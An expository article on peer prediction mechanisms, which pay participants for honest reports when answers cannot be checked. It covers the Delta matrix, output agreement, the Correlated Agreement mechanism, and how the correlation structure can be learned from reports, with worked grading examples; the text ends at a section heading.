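# Learning how participants' answers are related in peer prediction, and how many tasks it takes

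## What is peer prediction, and what does its designer not know?

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. There may be no correct answer, as with opinions about a restaurant's ambience, or finding it may take as much work as doing the whole job again. The organiser bases each participant's payment on how their answers compare with those of other participants. Researchers have proposed peer prediction for peer grading in large online courses, labelling images, reviewing restaurants and products, and refereeing papers and grant proposals. It belongs to mechanism design, the part of economics that studies which rules would lead self-interested people to behave as the writer of the rules wants. The writer is called the designer, and the set of rules is called the mechanism.

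### Two graders and no answer key

Suppose an online course asks two students, Ruth and Karl, to mark the same batch of essays as pass or fail. The instructor has no time to read the essays, so there is no answer key. Each essay is a task. Ruth reads it and forms a private judgement, her signal, then submits a report, which may differ from the signal. Her strategy is the rule she uses to choose her report. She might report honestly, pass every essay without reading it, report the opposite of her judgement, or toss a coin whenever she thinks an essay should fail. The instructor uses both students' reports to calculate a payment, in money or course credit.

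Ruth cannot know what Karl will report, so she compares her options by expected payment, the average she would earn if the same situation came up many times. The theory assumes that she wants to maximize this average and has no other stake in the grades, such as a friend among the authors. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither student can raise their own expected payment by changing strategy alone. Designers want both students reporting honestly to be an equilibrium, though it may be only one of several.

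The rest depends on how the two students' signals are related. The information structure, written P, gives the probability of each pair of signals on one essay. This example comes from *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), with labels added here.

| | Karl judges "pass" | Karl judges "fail" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth judges "pass" | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
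| Ruth judges "fail" | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

The totals are the marginals: each student, taken alone, judges 55% of essays a pass. If the two judgements had nothing to do with each other, both students would still judge the same essay a pass with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. They actually do so with probability 0.40, which is 0.0975 more. The same subtraction in every cell gives the Delta matrix:

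| | Karl judges "pass" | Karl judges "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth judges "pass" | 0.40 − 0.3025 = +0.0975 | 0.15 − 0.2475 = −0.0975 |
| Ruth judges "fail" | 0.15 − 0.2475 = −0.0975 | 0.30 − 0.2025 = +0.0975 |

A positive entry means that two signals occur together more often than they would by chance. Each row always sums to zero, because a row of P and the matching row of chance probabilities add up to the same marginal, here 0.55 or 0.45. The same is true of each column. With two signals, all four entries must therefore have the same absolute value, so a single number describes the whole relation. A five-point grading scale has 25 entries, and their signs are harder for the designer to guess.

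The instructor sees neither the signals nor P. Only the reports arrive, and the students may have shaped those to suit the payment rule.

### Paying for agreement

The obvious rule, called output agreement, is to pay both students whenever their reports match. The best-known case is the ESP game, in which two players see the same picture and score points when they type the same word. Under the matrix above, output agreement meets a first requirement, that Ruth does best by reporting honestly if Karl does. For example, if she judges an essay a fail, Karl agrees with probability 0.30/0.45, or two thirds, so she is more likely to match his report by reporting a fail.

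That success depends on the particular numbers. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), the paper that gave peer prediction its name, works through a case where paying buyers for matching reports fails. A product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the quality is high and 0.45 if it is low, so the overall probability is 0.65. A buyer who has a bad experience lowers her opinion of the product, but she still expects the next buyer to have a good experience with probability 0.54. If the organiser pays her for matching the next buyer's report, she will report a good experience she did not have.

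The two buyers' signals in this example are positively related, since the Delta matrix has +0.04 on the diagonal and −0.04 off it. A bad experience raises the probability of another bad experience from 0.35 to 0.46, but that is still less than half. Plain agreement therefore needs a stronger condition, which *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) calls self-dominating beliefs. Whatever a participant observes, she must think it is also her peer's most likely observation. People with unusual signals often fail this condition, and they may be the people an organiser most wants to hear from.

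Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, found that such a rule elicits common knowledge rather than private signals. Common knowledge is what all players know, know that the others know, and so on. For example, a player who recognises a woodcock types "bird", because the other player may not know the species. They also proved that no mechanism can guarantee a strict equilibrium with more specific answers than this unless the designer assumes something about the information structure. In their counterexample, one player is well informed and the others observe nothing, so the others' reports contain no information about what she saw, and a payment rule based on those reports cannot reward her for reporting it.

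### When the designer knows P

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser made the strong assumption that the designer knows P. The buyer still reports only her experience. The designer uses P to work out what a buyer with that experience should expect another buyer to report, and pays her according to how well this forecast fits the other buyer's actual report. The payment formula is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster earns the most, on average, by stating the probabilities she really believes. One such rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

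In the example, an honest report of a bad experience produces the forecast "good 0.54, bad 0.46", which matches the buyer's own belief and gives her an expected score of −0.69. If she pretends to have had a good experience, the designer scores her on "good 0.71, bad 0.29", and her expected score falls to −0.75. Honesty is now the better choice, even though she expects to be in the minority. The designer can add a constant to make the negative scores positive, or multiply them all to cover the effort of trying the product. This argument works as long as different signals lead to different forecasts. Miller and colleagues showed that this condition holds for practically every information structure of the kind they studied.

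So honesty is an equilibrium, but so is both buyers reporting "good" whatever their experience. Each report then produces the forecast "good 0.71", and the other buyer always reports "good", so each scores −0.34, which is better than the −0.63 that two honest buyers average. A buyer who alone switched to "bad" would score −0.62. This equilibrium is called uninformative because the reports don't depend on the signals, and it takes the buyers no work.

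In an example from Jurca and Faltings (2009), *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, customers rate a plumber, and the rule pays $1.54 for two matching positive reports, $2.62 for two matching negative ones and nothing for a mismatch. Under the example's assumed probabilities, honesty earns about a dollar more than lying after either kind of service, and honest customers average about $1.40. But if all customers report bad service, whatever they saw, they earn $2.62 every time. Jurca and Faltings cite their own 2005 result that, with two possible answers and each report compared with a single peer's, every payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has a dishonest equilibrium that pays more.

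Miller and colleagues anticipated collusion. If the designer balances the budget, so that payments sum to zero, the participants cannot all profit from a lie. But colluding can still save them effort. Buyers who all say "good" without trying the product each receive zero, which is also what equally skilled honest buyers expect.

It is less clear how much this matters with real people. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes an experiment on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk in which participants were honest more often for a flat fee than under peer-prediction payments. Kong and colleagues point out that the task took almost no effort and that the experimenters had not told participants that honesty was an equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study in which uninformative equilibria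 did not appear to be a problem, but participants had many possible answers to choose from, which makes coordination harder.

Kong and colleagues also found that, for a single question with two possible answers, a designer can make honesty pay more than every other equilibrium by choosing the scoring rule carefully and modifying the payments slightly. The designer must still know P. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists that requirement and the better-paid dishonest equilibria as the two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice. Miller and colleagues suggested estimating the probabilities from past ratings. An instructor with a new essay question has no past ratings, and old ratings help only if the raters were honest.

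### What more tasks add

With one essay, the instructor cannot tell whether Ruth and Karl agree because both read it or because both pass everything. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses other essays for comparison. Honest students agree on the same essay with probability 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. Ruth's report on one essay and Karl's report on a different one are independent, so they match only by chance, with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. The instructor pays for agreement on the same essay and charges for agreement across different essays, so the expected payment is 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195, which is the sum of the two diagonal entries of the Delta matrix.

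If both students pass every essay, they always agree, both on the same essay and across different essays, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Ruth also earns zero on average if only she ignores the essays and Karl grades honestly, because her expected payment is then a sum over whole columns of the Delta matrix, and each column sums to zero.

If buyers rate several similar products, the comparison also gives the buyer with the bad experience a reason to report honestly. Her honest report matches her peer's on the same product with probability 0.46, against a chance rate of 0.35, so she gains 0.11 on average. A false report would match with probability 0.54, but its chance rate is 0.65, so she would lose 0.11 on average.

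This takes three essays. Both students mark essay A, the bonus task. The instructor computes the charge from Ruth's report on B and Karl's report on C, the penalty tasks. The students must not know which essay has which role, so the instructor assigns the roles at random after they have reported. The essays must also be independent of one another and alike before anyone reads them, meaning that the same P applies to each.

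Learning P is a separate reason for wanting more tasks. In the pass/fail case, the instructor doesn't need to estimate P and only has to assume that matching judgements are positively correlated. Shnayder and colleagues emphasise that their incentives hold with as few as two participants and three tasks when the designer already knows which pairs of signals have positive Delta entries. A designer who doesn't know this must learn it by estimating the matrix from reports on many tasks. Even for the two students, the estimate becomes precise only slowly. With honest reports, the standard error for the 0.0975 entry is roughly 0.07 after ten essays and roughly 0.02 after a hundred. A finer grading scale adds entries to estimate and leaves fewer observations for each.

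### The vocabulary of guarantees

A peer prediction mechanism is minimal if participants report only their signals. "Pass or fail?" is a minimal question, while "What share of other graders would pass this essay?" asks for a belief. Shnayder and colleagues prefer minimal designs because belief questions make for clumsy interfaces and because people reason badly about probabilities.

A mechanism is detail-free if its designer needs no prior knowledge of P. The scoring-rule method above is not detail-free, because the instructor needs the table to compute any forecast. A designer can make a mechanism detail-free by estimating P from the reports, or by finding a payment formula that gives the right incentives for every P in some broad class. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*. They treat P as unknown and look for formulas whose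 average payment never rises when a participant distorts the reports.

The third term is a consistent strategy, in which the participant applies the same rule, possibly a random one, separately to every task. Ruth's strategy is consistent if she reports every "pass" honestly and tosses a coin to decide what to report for every "fail". It is not consistent if she reads the whole batch first and then makes sure that at least one essay passes. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, calls the wider class, which also includes strategies that depend on the whole batch, joint-task strategies. He notes that they may come naturally to students who receive all their grading at once. Most guarantees in the field cover only consistent strategies.

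The guarantees themselves come in three main kinds. A strategy profile, in this table, is one strategy for each participant.

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informed truthfulness | No profile pays more than honesty by all, and any profile in which someone ignores their signals pays strictly less. | Passing every essay unread earns less than honest grading. On a finer scale, merging two neighbouring grades might tie with honesty but cannot beat it. |
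| Strong truthfulness | Honesty by all pays strictly more than every other profile, except a relabelling that all share. | Ruth and Karl can match the honest payment only if both swap "pass" and "fail". |
| Dominant truthfulness | Honesty maximises one's expected payment whatever consistent strategies the others use. | Ruth does best by honesty even if Karl fails half the essays he thinks should pass. |

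Strong truthfulness implies informed truthfulness but not dominant truthfulness. For example, paying Ruth and Karl for same-essay agreement minus cross-essay agreement is strongly truthful, because joint honesty earns 0.195, jointly swapping the labels also earns 0.195, and every other pair of strategies earns less. But if Karl alone swaps his labels, Ruth earns −0.195 by being honest and would earn more by swapping hers too, so honesty is not a dominant strategy.

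A flat fee satisfies dominant truthfulness, because no report can change anyone's payment, but it gives nobody a reason to read the essays. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) therefore requires nontrivial expected payments as well as dominant truthfulness.

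## Why must a payment rule know which answers go together?

The rule that pays Ruth and Karl for agreeing on the same essay, and charges them for agreeing across different essays, works because their judgements tend to match. Answers can be related in other ways. Two judges with opposite tastes tend to disagree, and on a five-point scale a 4 from one grader may make both a 4 and a 5 from the other more likely. A designer can adapt the payment to such cases by changing the score matrix S, a table that gives the score for each pair of reports. To pay for agreement, the designer sets S to 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

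### Bonus tasks and penalty tasks

Shnayder and colleagues define the scheme of bonus and penalty tasks for any score matrix. For each bonus task, the organiser looks up the score of the two reports on it. The organiser then draws one of Ruth's penalty tasks and a different one of Karl's, and subtracts the score of Ruth's report on the first paired with Karl's report on the second. There can be several bonus tasks, and the two participants need to share at least one task, but not all of them.

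Suppose Ruth marks essays A and B, while Karl marks B, C and D. Only B can be the bonus task. Both pass it, so under the agreement table they score 1. Ruth failed A, and Karl failed C but passed D. If the organiser draws C, Ruth's report on A agrees with Karl's on C, and the payment is 1 − 1 = 0. If the organiser draws D, the two reports differ, and the payment is 1 − 0 = 1. The organiser could also subtract the average penalty over both draws, 0.5, which leaves the expected payment unchanged and makes the actual payment depend less on luck.

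### What a pair of strategies earns

Write i for Ruth's signal on a task and j for Karl's. Suppose first that neither of them randomizes, so Ruth reports F(i) and Karl reports G(j). On a bonus task the signals i and j occur together with probability P(i, j), and the reports then score S(F(i), G(j)). On the two penalty tasks the signals are independent, so i and j occur with probability P(i)P(j), the product of the marginals, and the reports score the same S(F(i), G(j)). Subtracting the second average from the first leaves the Delta matrix, written Δ:

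E(F, G) = Σ Δ(i, j) · S(F(i), G(j)), summed over all i and j.

If every score in this formula is 0 or 1, the strategies and the score matrix together select some entries of the Delta matrix, and the participants earn the sum of those entries.

Randomizing doesn't raise the best achievable expected payment. The expected payment is linear in each participant's strategy, so a participant who tosses a coin to choose between two strategies expects to earn the average of their payments. Using one strategy on some essays and another on the rest doesn't help Ruth either. Shnayder and colleagues show that if each participant sees the tasks in a random order, her expected payment is the same as if she had mixed those strategies on every essay.

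Under plain agreement, Ruth earned zero if she ignored the essays while Karl graded honestly. The formula extends this to every score matrix and to anything Karl does. If she always reports r, the score S(r, G(j)) no longer depends on i, so

E = Σ_j S(r, G(j)) · Σ_i Δ(i, j) = 0,

because every column of the Delta matrix sums to zero. The designer can therefore choose S freely without ever rewarding someone who skips the work. If honesty earns a positive amount, however small, the organiser can multiply all payments until they cover the cost of reading. The remaining problem is to choose S so that no other strategies earn more than honesty.

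### Two answers that tend to agree

Dasgupta and Ghosh solved this problem for two positively correlated answers, using the agreement table. In their model each essay is truly good or bad, and a grader's proficiency is the probability of judging it correctly. Proficiency is one half for a grader who makes no effort and higher for one who does. If Ruth has proficiency p, Karl has proficiency q, and a share h of the essays is good, two honest graders each expect

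2(2p − 1)(2q − 1) · h(1 − h)

per bonus task. (For equal proficiencies the paper prints this without the factor 2, a slip that does not affect its argument.) With p = q = 0.8 and half the essays good, the payment is 0.18. If Ruth reads more carefully and raises her proficiency to 0.9, it rises to 0.24, so the rule rewards care as well as honesty. The payment shrinks when nearly all essays are of one kind. If 95% are good, the two graders with proficiency 0.8 expect only 0.03, and the organiser has to scale the payments up a great deal to make reading worthwhile.

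Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort with honest reports is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. It is also an equilibrium for everybody to toss coins and earn zero, because nobody gains by being the only one to read. They remove this equilibrium with a few trusted graders, such as teaching assistants. If there is any chance that the organiser will compare Ruth with a trusted grader, reading earns her a positive amount on average, while tossing a coin still earns zero. The organiser need not know which graders are trustworthy. But Ruth's gain from reading is proportional to the chance of being compared with a trusted grader, so if reading takes a lot of effort and trusted graders are rare, the payments must be large.

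### Two answers that tend to disagree

The formula for the payment turns negative if one grader's proficiency falls below one half. Something similar happens when there is no true quality and two people simply have opposite tastes. Suppose Ruth now likes the essays that she used to dislike, while Karl judges as before:

| | Karl judges "pass" | Karl judges "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth judges "pass" | 0.15 | 0.30 |
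| Ruth judges "fail" | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Under the agreement table, honest reporting now earns 0.30 − 0.495 = −0.195, the same as when only one student swapped the labels. Ruth would earn +0.195 by reporting the opposite of what she thinks. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) therefore lists positive correlation between every pair of participants as a condition of the Dasgupta-Ghosh guarantee.

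The remedy is to pay for disagreement. With 0 on the diagonal of the score matrix and 1 elsewhere, honesty again earns 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195. To choose between the two tables, the designer only needs to know whether tastes are shared or opposed, but no payment rule can make honesty strictly the best reply to honesty without that knowledge. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) proved this in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* by comparing a world with its relabelled version. When tastes are opposed, an honest Ruth sends the same reports that a lying Ruth would send when tastes are shared, and the reverse is also true. The organiser sees only reports, so the payments must be the same too. A rule that pays more for honesty than for lying in one world therefore pays more for lying in the other.

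This argument holds for any payment formula and any number of tasks. It holds even if the rule first estimates the correlation from the reports, because the estimate would be the same in both cases. A designer can either rule out one of the two worlds in advance or accept a weaker guarantee, like that of the DMI mechanism, under which relabelling pays as much as honesty.

### When three answers are enough to break the rule

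With more than two answers, paying for agreement works if the signals are categorical, meaning that one participant seeing an answer raises the probability that the other sees the same answer and lowers the probability of every different answer. The Delta matrix then has positive entries on its diagonal and negative entries everywhere else. Shnayder and colleagues expect this to hold for a question such as whether the animal in a photo swims, flies or walks. It also holds in a simple model of error, where each participant sees the true answer with probability greater than 1/n and otherwise sees a wrong answer drawn uniformly at random.

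Dasgupta and Ghosh had not settled the case of questions with more than two answers. When signals are categorical, honest participants earn the sum of the diagonal under the agreement table. The diagonal contains all the positive entries and no negative ones, so no selection of entries has a larger sum. Unless both participants relabel the answers in the same way, any other pair of strategies earns less, because it omits a diagonal entry or includes a negative one. The rule is therefore strongly truthful.

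Now suppose Ruth and Karl label photographs as "ape", "monkey" or "leopard". Each of them sees an ape in 30% of the photographs, a monkey in 30% and a leopard in 40%, and they sometimes confuse apes with monkeys. One sees an ape and the other a monkey more often than by chance, with probability 0.11 against 0.09 for each order. The full Delta matrix, with invented numbers, is:

| | Karl sees an ape | Karl sees a monkey | Karl sees a leopard |
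|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth sees an ape | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| Ruth sees a monkey | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.07 |
| Ruth sees a leopard | −0.07 | −0.07 | +0.14 |

If both report honestly, they earn 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.24 under the agreement table. If both write "ape" for every ape and every monkey, their reports also match when one sees an ape and the other a monkey, which adds the two entries of 0.02 and raises their payment to 0.28.

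Honesty is still an equilibrium. If Karl is honest and Ruth sees a monkey, writing "monkey" adds 0.05 to her expected payment, while "ape" adds only 0.02. But merging the two labels is also an equilibrium. If Karl never writes "monkey", that word earns Ruth nothing, while "ape" adds 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. The organiser then pays more for labels that no longer distinguish the two animals.

The same thing happens whenever the signals are not categorical and the Delta matrix is symmetric, as it is when the participants are interchangeable. There must then be two different answers i and j whose entry Δ(i, j) is zero or positive. Either the categorical condition fails at such an entry, or it fails because some diagonal entry is zero or negative. In the second case, another entry in the same row must be zero or positive because the row sums to zero. If both participants report i whenever they see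 i or j, their payment changes by Δ(i, j) + Δ(j, i), which by symmetry is twice Δ(i, j). If Δ(i, j) is positive, merging the two answers pays more than honesty. If it is zero, merging pays the same, so the rule is still not strongly truthful. Without symmetry, Δ(j, i) could be negative and outweigh Δ(i, j), so this proof would not apply.

### Grades from one to five

Ordered scales are where the categorical condition looks least plausible. If Ruth gives an essay a 4, Karl becomes more likely to give it a 4, but probably also more likely to give it a 3 or a 5. The Delta matrix then has a band of positive entries around the diagonal. Here is an invented example in which each grader uses every grade equally often:

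| | Karl: 1 | Karl: 2 | Karl: 3 | Karl: 4 | Karl: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: 1 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Ruth: 2 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Ruth: 3 | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Ruth: 4 | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Ruth: 5 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.06 |

Under the agreement table, honest graders earn 0.20, the sum of the diagonal. If both graders merge 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, they turn the five-point scale into a three-point one and earn 0.28.

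Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this is, using peer grades from a large provider of online courses. They estimated a Delta matrix for each of 104 questions from 17 courses. Each question had more than 100 submissions, and there were 325,523 assessments in total. The questions offered at most five grades, most often three. The categorical condition held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none of those with four or five. When they averaged the matrices for the larger scales, the positive band around the diagonal was clearly visible.

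The students' reports stood in for what the students really thought. Some of the signs may also be wrong, because with only a few hundred pairs of grades, an entry close to zero can come out positive or negative by chance. But a great many signs would have to be wrong for the agreement table to suit most of these questions.

### The Correlated Agreement mechanism

Shnayder and colleagues' solution is to let the Delta matrix decide which reports count as matching. Their Correlated Agreement mechanism, or CA, uses the same bonus and penalty tasks. Its score matrix has a 1 wherever the Delta matrix is positive and a 0 everywhere else. For the five grades, it is:

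| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

CA is informed truthful for every information structure in which the two signals are related at all. If both participants are honest, the selected entries are exactly the positive ones, so

E(honest, honest) = sum of all positive Δ(i, j).

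Every score is still 0 or 1 under any other pair of strategies, so that pair also selects some set of entries. No set has a larger sum than the set of all positive entries, so no pair of strategies earns more than honest reporting. If either participant ignores the signals, both earn zero, which is strictly less than they earn by reporting honestly.

In the five-grade example, honest graders now earn 0.32. Graders who merge 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 can earn at most 0.28, the same as before. Graders no longer need to merge grades to be paid for near misses, and merging now loses them credit for some near misses. For example, if both graders write 1 in place of 2, and one sees an essay as a 2 while the other sees it as a 3, they report 1 and 3 and earn nothing.

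CA also covers the two simpler cases. Its score matrix is the agreement table when signals are categorical, and the table that pays for disagreement in the case of Ruth and Karl, who have opposite tastes.

The designer needs to know only the signs of the entries. Two participants and three tasks are then enough, however many answers the question has. Zheng and colleagues describe a variant that needs only two tasks. Both participants do both tasks, and the penalty compares one participant's report on the first with the other's report on the second.

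The guarantee applies to average payments, while a single payment from three tasks depends mostly on luck. When Ruth and Karl have similar tastes, one bonus task pays −1, 0 or 1, with an average of 0.195 and a standard deviation of about 0.68. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, compared several mechanisms and found that rewards varied less under CA than under the others. They also found that graders gained little from effort under any of the mechanisms, because peers disagreed so often.

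### Answers that the signs cannot separate

In the photograph example, CA gives a score of 1 to "ape" with "monkey" as well as to exact matches. Honest reporting and calling every ape and monkey an "ape" both earn 0.28, so merging the two labels now does as well as honesty but no better. Shnayder and colleagues call such signals clustered, meaning that two answers have identical rows or identical columns in the sign table. CA treats these answers as interchangeable. The five grades are not clustered, because 1 goes with 1 and 2 while 2 goes with 1, 2 and 3, and so on up the scale.

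Three-point scales are especially prone to clustering. The middle answer cannot be positively correlated with all three answers, because its row must sum to zero. So if the matrix is symmetric with a positive diagonal and no zeros, either the signals are categorical or exactly one pair of different answers goes together, and those two answers have the same signs in their rows. In the peer-grading data, roughly half of the 104 questions had no clustered signals. For those questions CA is strongly truthful, except in the rarer case where the two participants relabel the answers differently and the sign table stays the same.

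Shnayder and colleagues do not regard the ties as a serious problem. A participant who has looked at the photograph has no reason to lie about it, and one who has not looked earns nothing. This defence depends on their assumption that a participant either does the work or doesn't. If telling apes from monkeys takes extra care, CA gives participants no reason to take that care.

No other way of using the signs can fix this. If two rows of the sign table are identical, exchanging the corresponding rows of the Delta matrix gives another possible world with the same signs. A designer who knows only the signs must use the same score matrix in both worlds. As in the argument about opposite tastes, honesty in one world produces the same reports as swapping the two answers in the other, so honesty cannot be strictly better than swapping in both. Shnayder and colleagues proved that, if the Delta matrix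 has no zero entries, no bonus-and-penalty rule that uses only the signs is strongly truthful where CA is not.

Knowing the exact matrix does not always help. They also proved that for some information structures no score matrix makes the bonus-and-penalty mechanism strongly truthful, and the photographs are such a case. For any score matrix, let A be the sum of the scores for the two exact matches, ape with ape and monkey with monkey, and let B be the sum for the two mixed pairs. If Ruth alone swaps the words "ape" and "monkey", the payment falls by 0.03(A − B), so strong truthfulness requires A to be greater than B. But suppose both participants merge the two animals, either always writing "ape" or always writing "monkey". The average payment from these two mergers exceeds the honest payment by 0.02(A − B), so if A is greater than B, at least one merger pays more than honesty.

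The designer therefore has to choose between the agreement table, which makes honesty strictly the best reply to honesty but pays more for merging, and CA, which never pays more for merging but leaves participants indifferent between two of their answers.

### Impressions that are finer than the answers

All of this assumes that participants have exactly as many signals as there are answers. A real grader has a more detailed impression of an essay and must decide which impressions count as a "pass". In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) modelled the impression as a number, the sum of the essay's quality and the grader's error, each drawn from a bell curve. A grader passes an essay if the number exceeds a threshold.

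Suppose quality and error both have a variance of 1, and the instructor announces a threshold of 1, which 76% of impressions fall below. Ruth reads an essay that seems to her exactly at the threshold. Karl will fail it with probability 0.66, which is lower than the 0.76 for an average essay. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, "fail" therefore earns her 0.66 − 0.76 = −0.10 and "pass" earns +0.10. She also does better by passing essays that seem slightly below the threshold, and so does every other grader, so the threshold they use drifts down. It settles at zero, where graders pass half of the essays regardless of the threshold the instructor announced.

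Frongillo and colleagues found that, with three answers and the agreement table, graders can stop using the middle answer even without colluding. They keep using it only if the variance of quality is at least about 1.5 times the variance of their errors. With four answers, the required ratio is about 4. A score matrix that also rewards neighbouring answers, like CA's for the five grades, kept all four answers in use even when errors were as large as the differences in quality. Such a matrix could not keep all three answers in use, because the middle one would match every answer and its bonus and penalty would always cancel.

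These results are mostly numerical and depend on the bell curves. When the distribution of quality had several peaks, more than one threshold could be stable. But the results suggest that writing down the signs in advance is difficult for any designer, because the signs depend on where graders draw the lines between answers, and the payment rule can move those lines.

### Assuming the signs in federated learning

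Some designers still assume the signs. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) applies the agreement table to federated learning, in which several organisations train one AI model together without sharing their data. Each sends updates to a server, which cannot easily check them. In one version, a task is a single parameter of the model, and the report is whether the organisation's update raises or lowers it. With two possible answers, the categorical condition only requires each organisation to be right about the direction more than half the time. Witt and colleagues argue that this is easy to satisfy because the organisations all start from the same model and train it towards the same goal. The method also treats the parameters as independent tasks, which is a stronger assumption.

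In one test, a malicious participant reversed the direction of all its updates. CA, with signs estimated from the reports, still paid it in full, while the agreement table paid it less. The two mechanisms would have been identical with the correct signs, since there were only two answers. The reversed reports were probably negatively correlated with everyone else's, so CA counted mismatches as agreement. The agreement table avoided this because its signs were assumed rather than estimated. If all participants reversed their updates together, however, both mechanisms would pay them as much as if they had been honest. Witt and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that most participants are honest.

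## How is the relation learned from the reports being paid for, and how many tasks does that take?

An organiser who cannot write down the signs of the Delta matrix can estimate them from the reports, but the students who write those reports are also paid for them. Under a fixed score matrix, Ruth's report on an essay only earns her a score. If the organiser estimates the matrix from her reports, they also affect which pairs of answers score, and she might find a way to profit from that. If she and Karl both lie, the organiser learns how their lies are related.

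In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) contrast learning in peer prediction with learning in auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding honestly even if the seller has set a poor minimum price, so the seller can safely experiment with that price. In peer prediction, a badly chosen rule can make participants lie or stop working, which corrupts the data the organiser needs to learn a better rule.

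Participants may also mislead the organiser on purpose. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) considers workers who label data repeatedly while the organiser looks for the lowest payment that makes them try. By sending bad labels now, workers can convince the organiser that effort requires higher pay, and so earn more later. The proposed remedy is to divide the workers into groups and set each worker's reward using only data from the other groups.

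### Learning how common each answer is

According to Shnayder and colleagues, Witkowski and Parkes (2013) were the first to combine learning with peer prediction, in *Learning the Prior in Minimal Peer Prediction*. They estimated only how often participants give each answer, and used these frequencies in a method called shadowing. When there are two possible answers, the instructor starts from the share of "pass" among other reports, raises it a little if Ruth reports a pass, and lowers it a little if she reports a fail. The result is a forecast of Karl's report, and the instructor uses a proper scoring rule to pay Ruth based on the forecast's accuracy.

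Under the quadratic scoring rule, Ruth expects to earn more the closer this forecast is to her own belief. When she judges an essay a pass, she believes that Karl will pass it with probability 0.40/0.55, or 0.73. When she judges it a fail, the probability is 0.33. If the instructor's starting figure is between 0.33 and 0.73, she wants it raised after a pass and lowered after a fail, so she expects to earn strictly more by reporting honestly. The true share of passes is 0.55, and an estimate from fifty honest reports on different essays has a standard error of 0.07, so it falls inside this range about 99% of the time. For the buyers who rated a product, the range is narrower, from 0.54 to 0.71, so the organiser needs more reports. Witkowski and Parkes delay all payments until the estimated frequencies are accurate enough, and they give a bound on how many reports that takes.

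Their method still assumes that seeing an answer raises the probability that a peer sees the same answer by more than it raises the probability that the peer sees any other. If Ruth and Karl have opposite tastes, the instructor cannot learn this from the frequencies of "pass" and "fail", however many reports come in.

### Splitting the tasks in two

Shnayder and colleagues designed a detail-free version of CA that learns the relation itself. Suppose Ruth and Karl both mark 80 essays. Once they have reported, the instructor proceeds as follows:

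1. Split the essays at random into two halves, A and B, and divide each half into bonus essays and penalty essays.
2. On the bonus essays in B, count how often each pair of reports occurs. On the penalty essays in B, count how often each answer occurs, using only one student's report per essay.
3. Subtract the product of the answer frequencies from each pair's frequency. This gives an estimated Delta matrix for B.
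4. Write 1 where the estimate is positive and 0 elsewhere, and use this table to run CA on half A.
5. Do the same with the halves exchanged, so that the reports on A supply the table for B.

For example, half B might contain 20 bonus essays and 20 penalty essays. If 12 of the 20 reports on the penalty essays are "pass", the frequency of "pass" is 0.60. The instructor uses this figure for both students because the method treats them as interchangeable.

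| | Karl reports "pass" | Karl reports "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth reports "pass" | 9 of 20: 0.45 − 0.36 = +0.09 | 2 of 20: 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14 |
| Ruth reports "fail" | 4 of 20: 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04 | 5 of 20: 0.25 − 0.16 = +0.09 |

The estimates differ noticeably from the true values of ±0.0975. The rows no longer sum to zero because the two kinds of frequency come from different essays. But all four signs are right, so the instructor pays for agreement on half A.

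The split stops students from earning money by luck. Suppose Ruth and Karl toss coins for 25 essays and the instructor takes the signs from those same essays. If their reports happened to match slightly more often than expected, the instructor would pay them for matching. If they matched slightly less often, she would pay them for differing. Either way they would gain, averaging about 0.08 per bonus essay without reading anything, compared with 0.195 for honest graders. With the split, an accidental pattern in B has no connection with the reports on A, so the coin tossers earn zero on average, as they would under any fixed score matrix.

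### Why distorting the estimate doesn't pay

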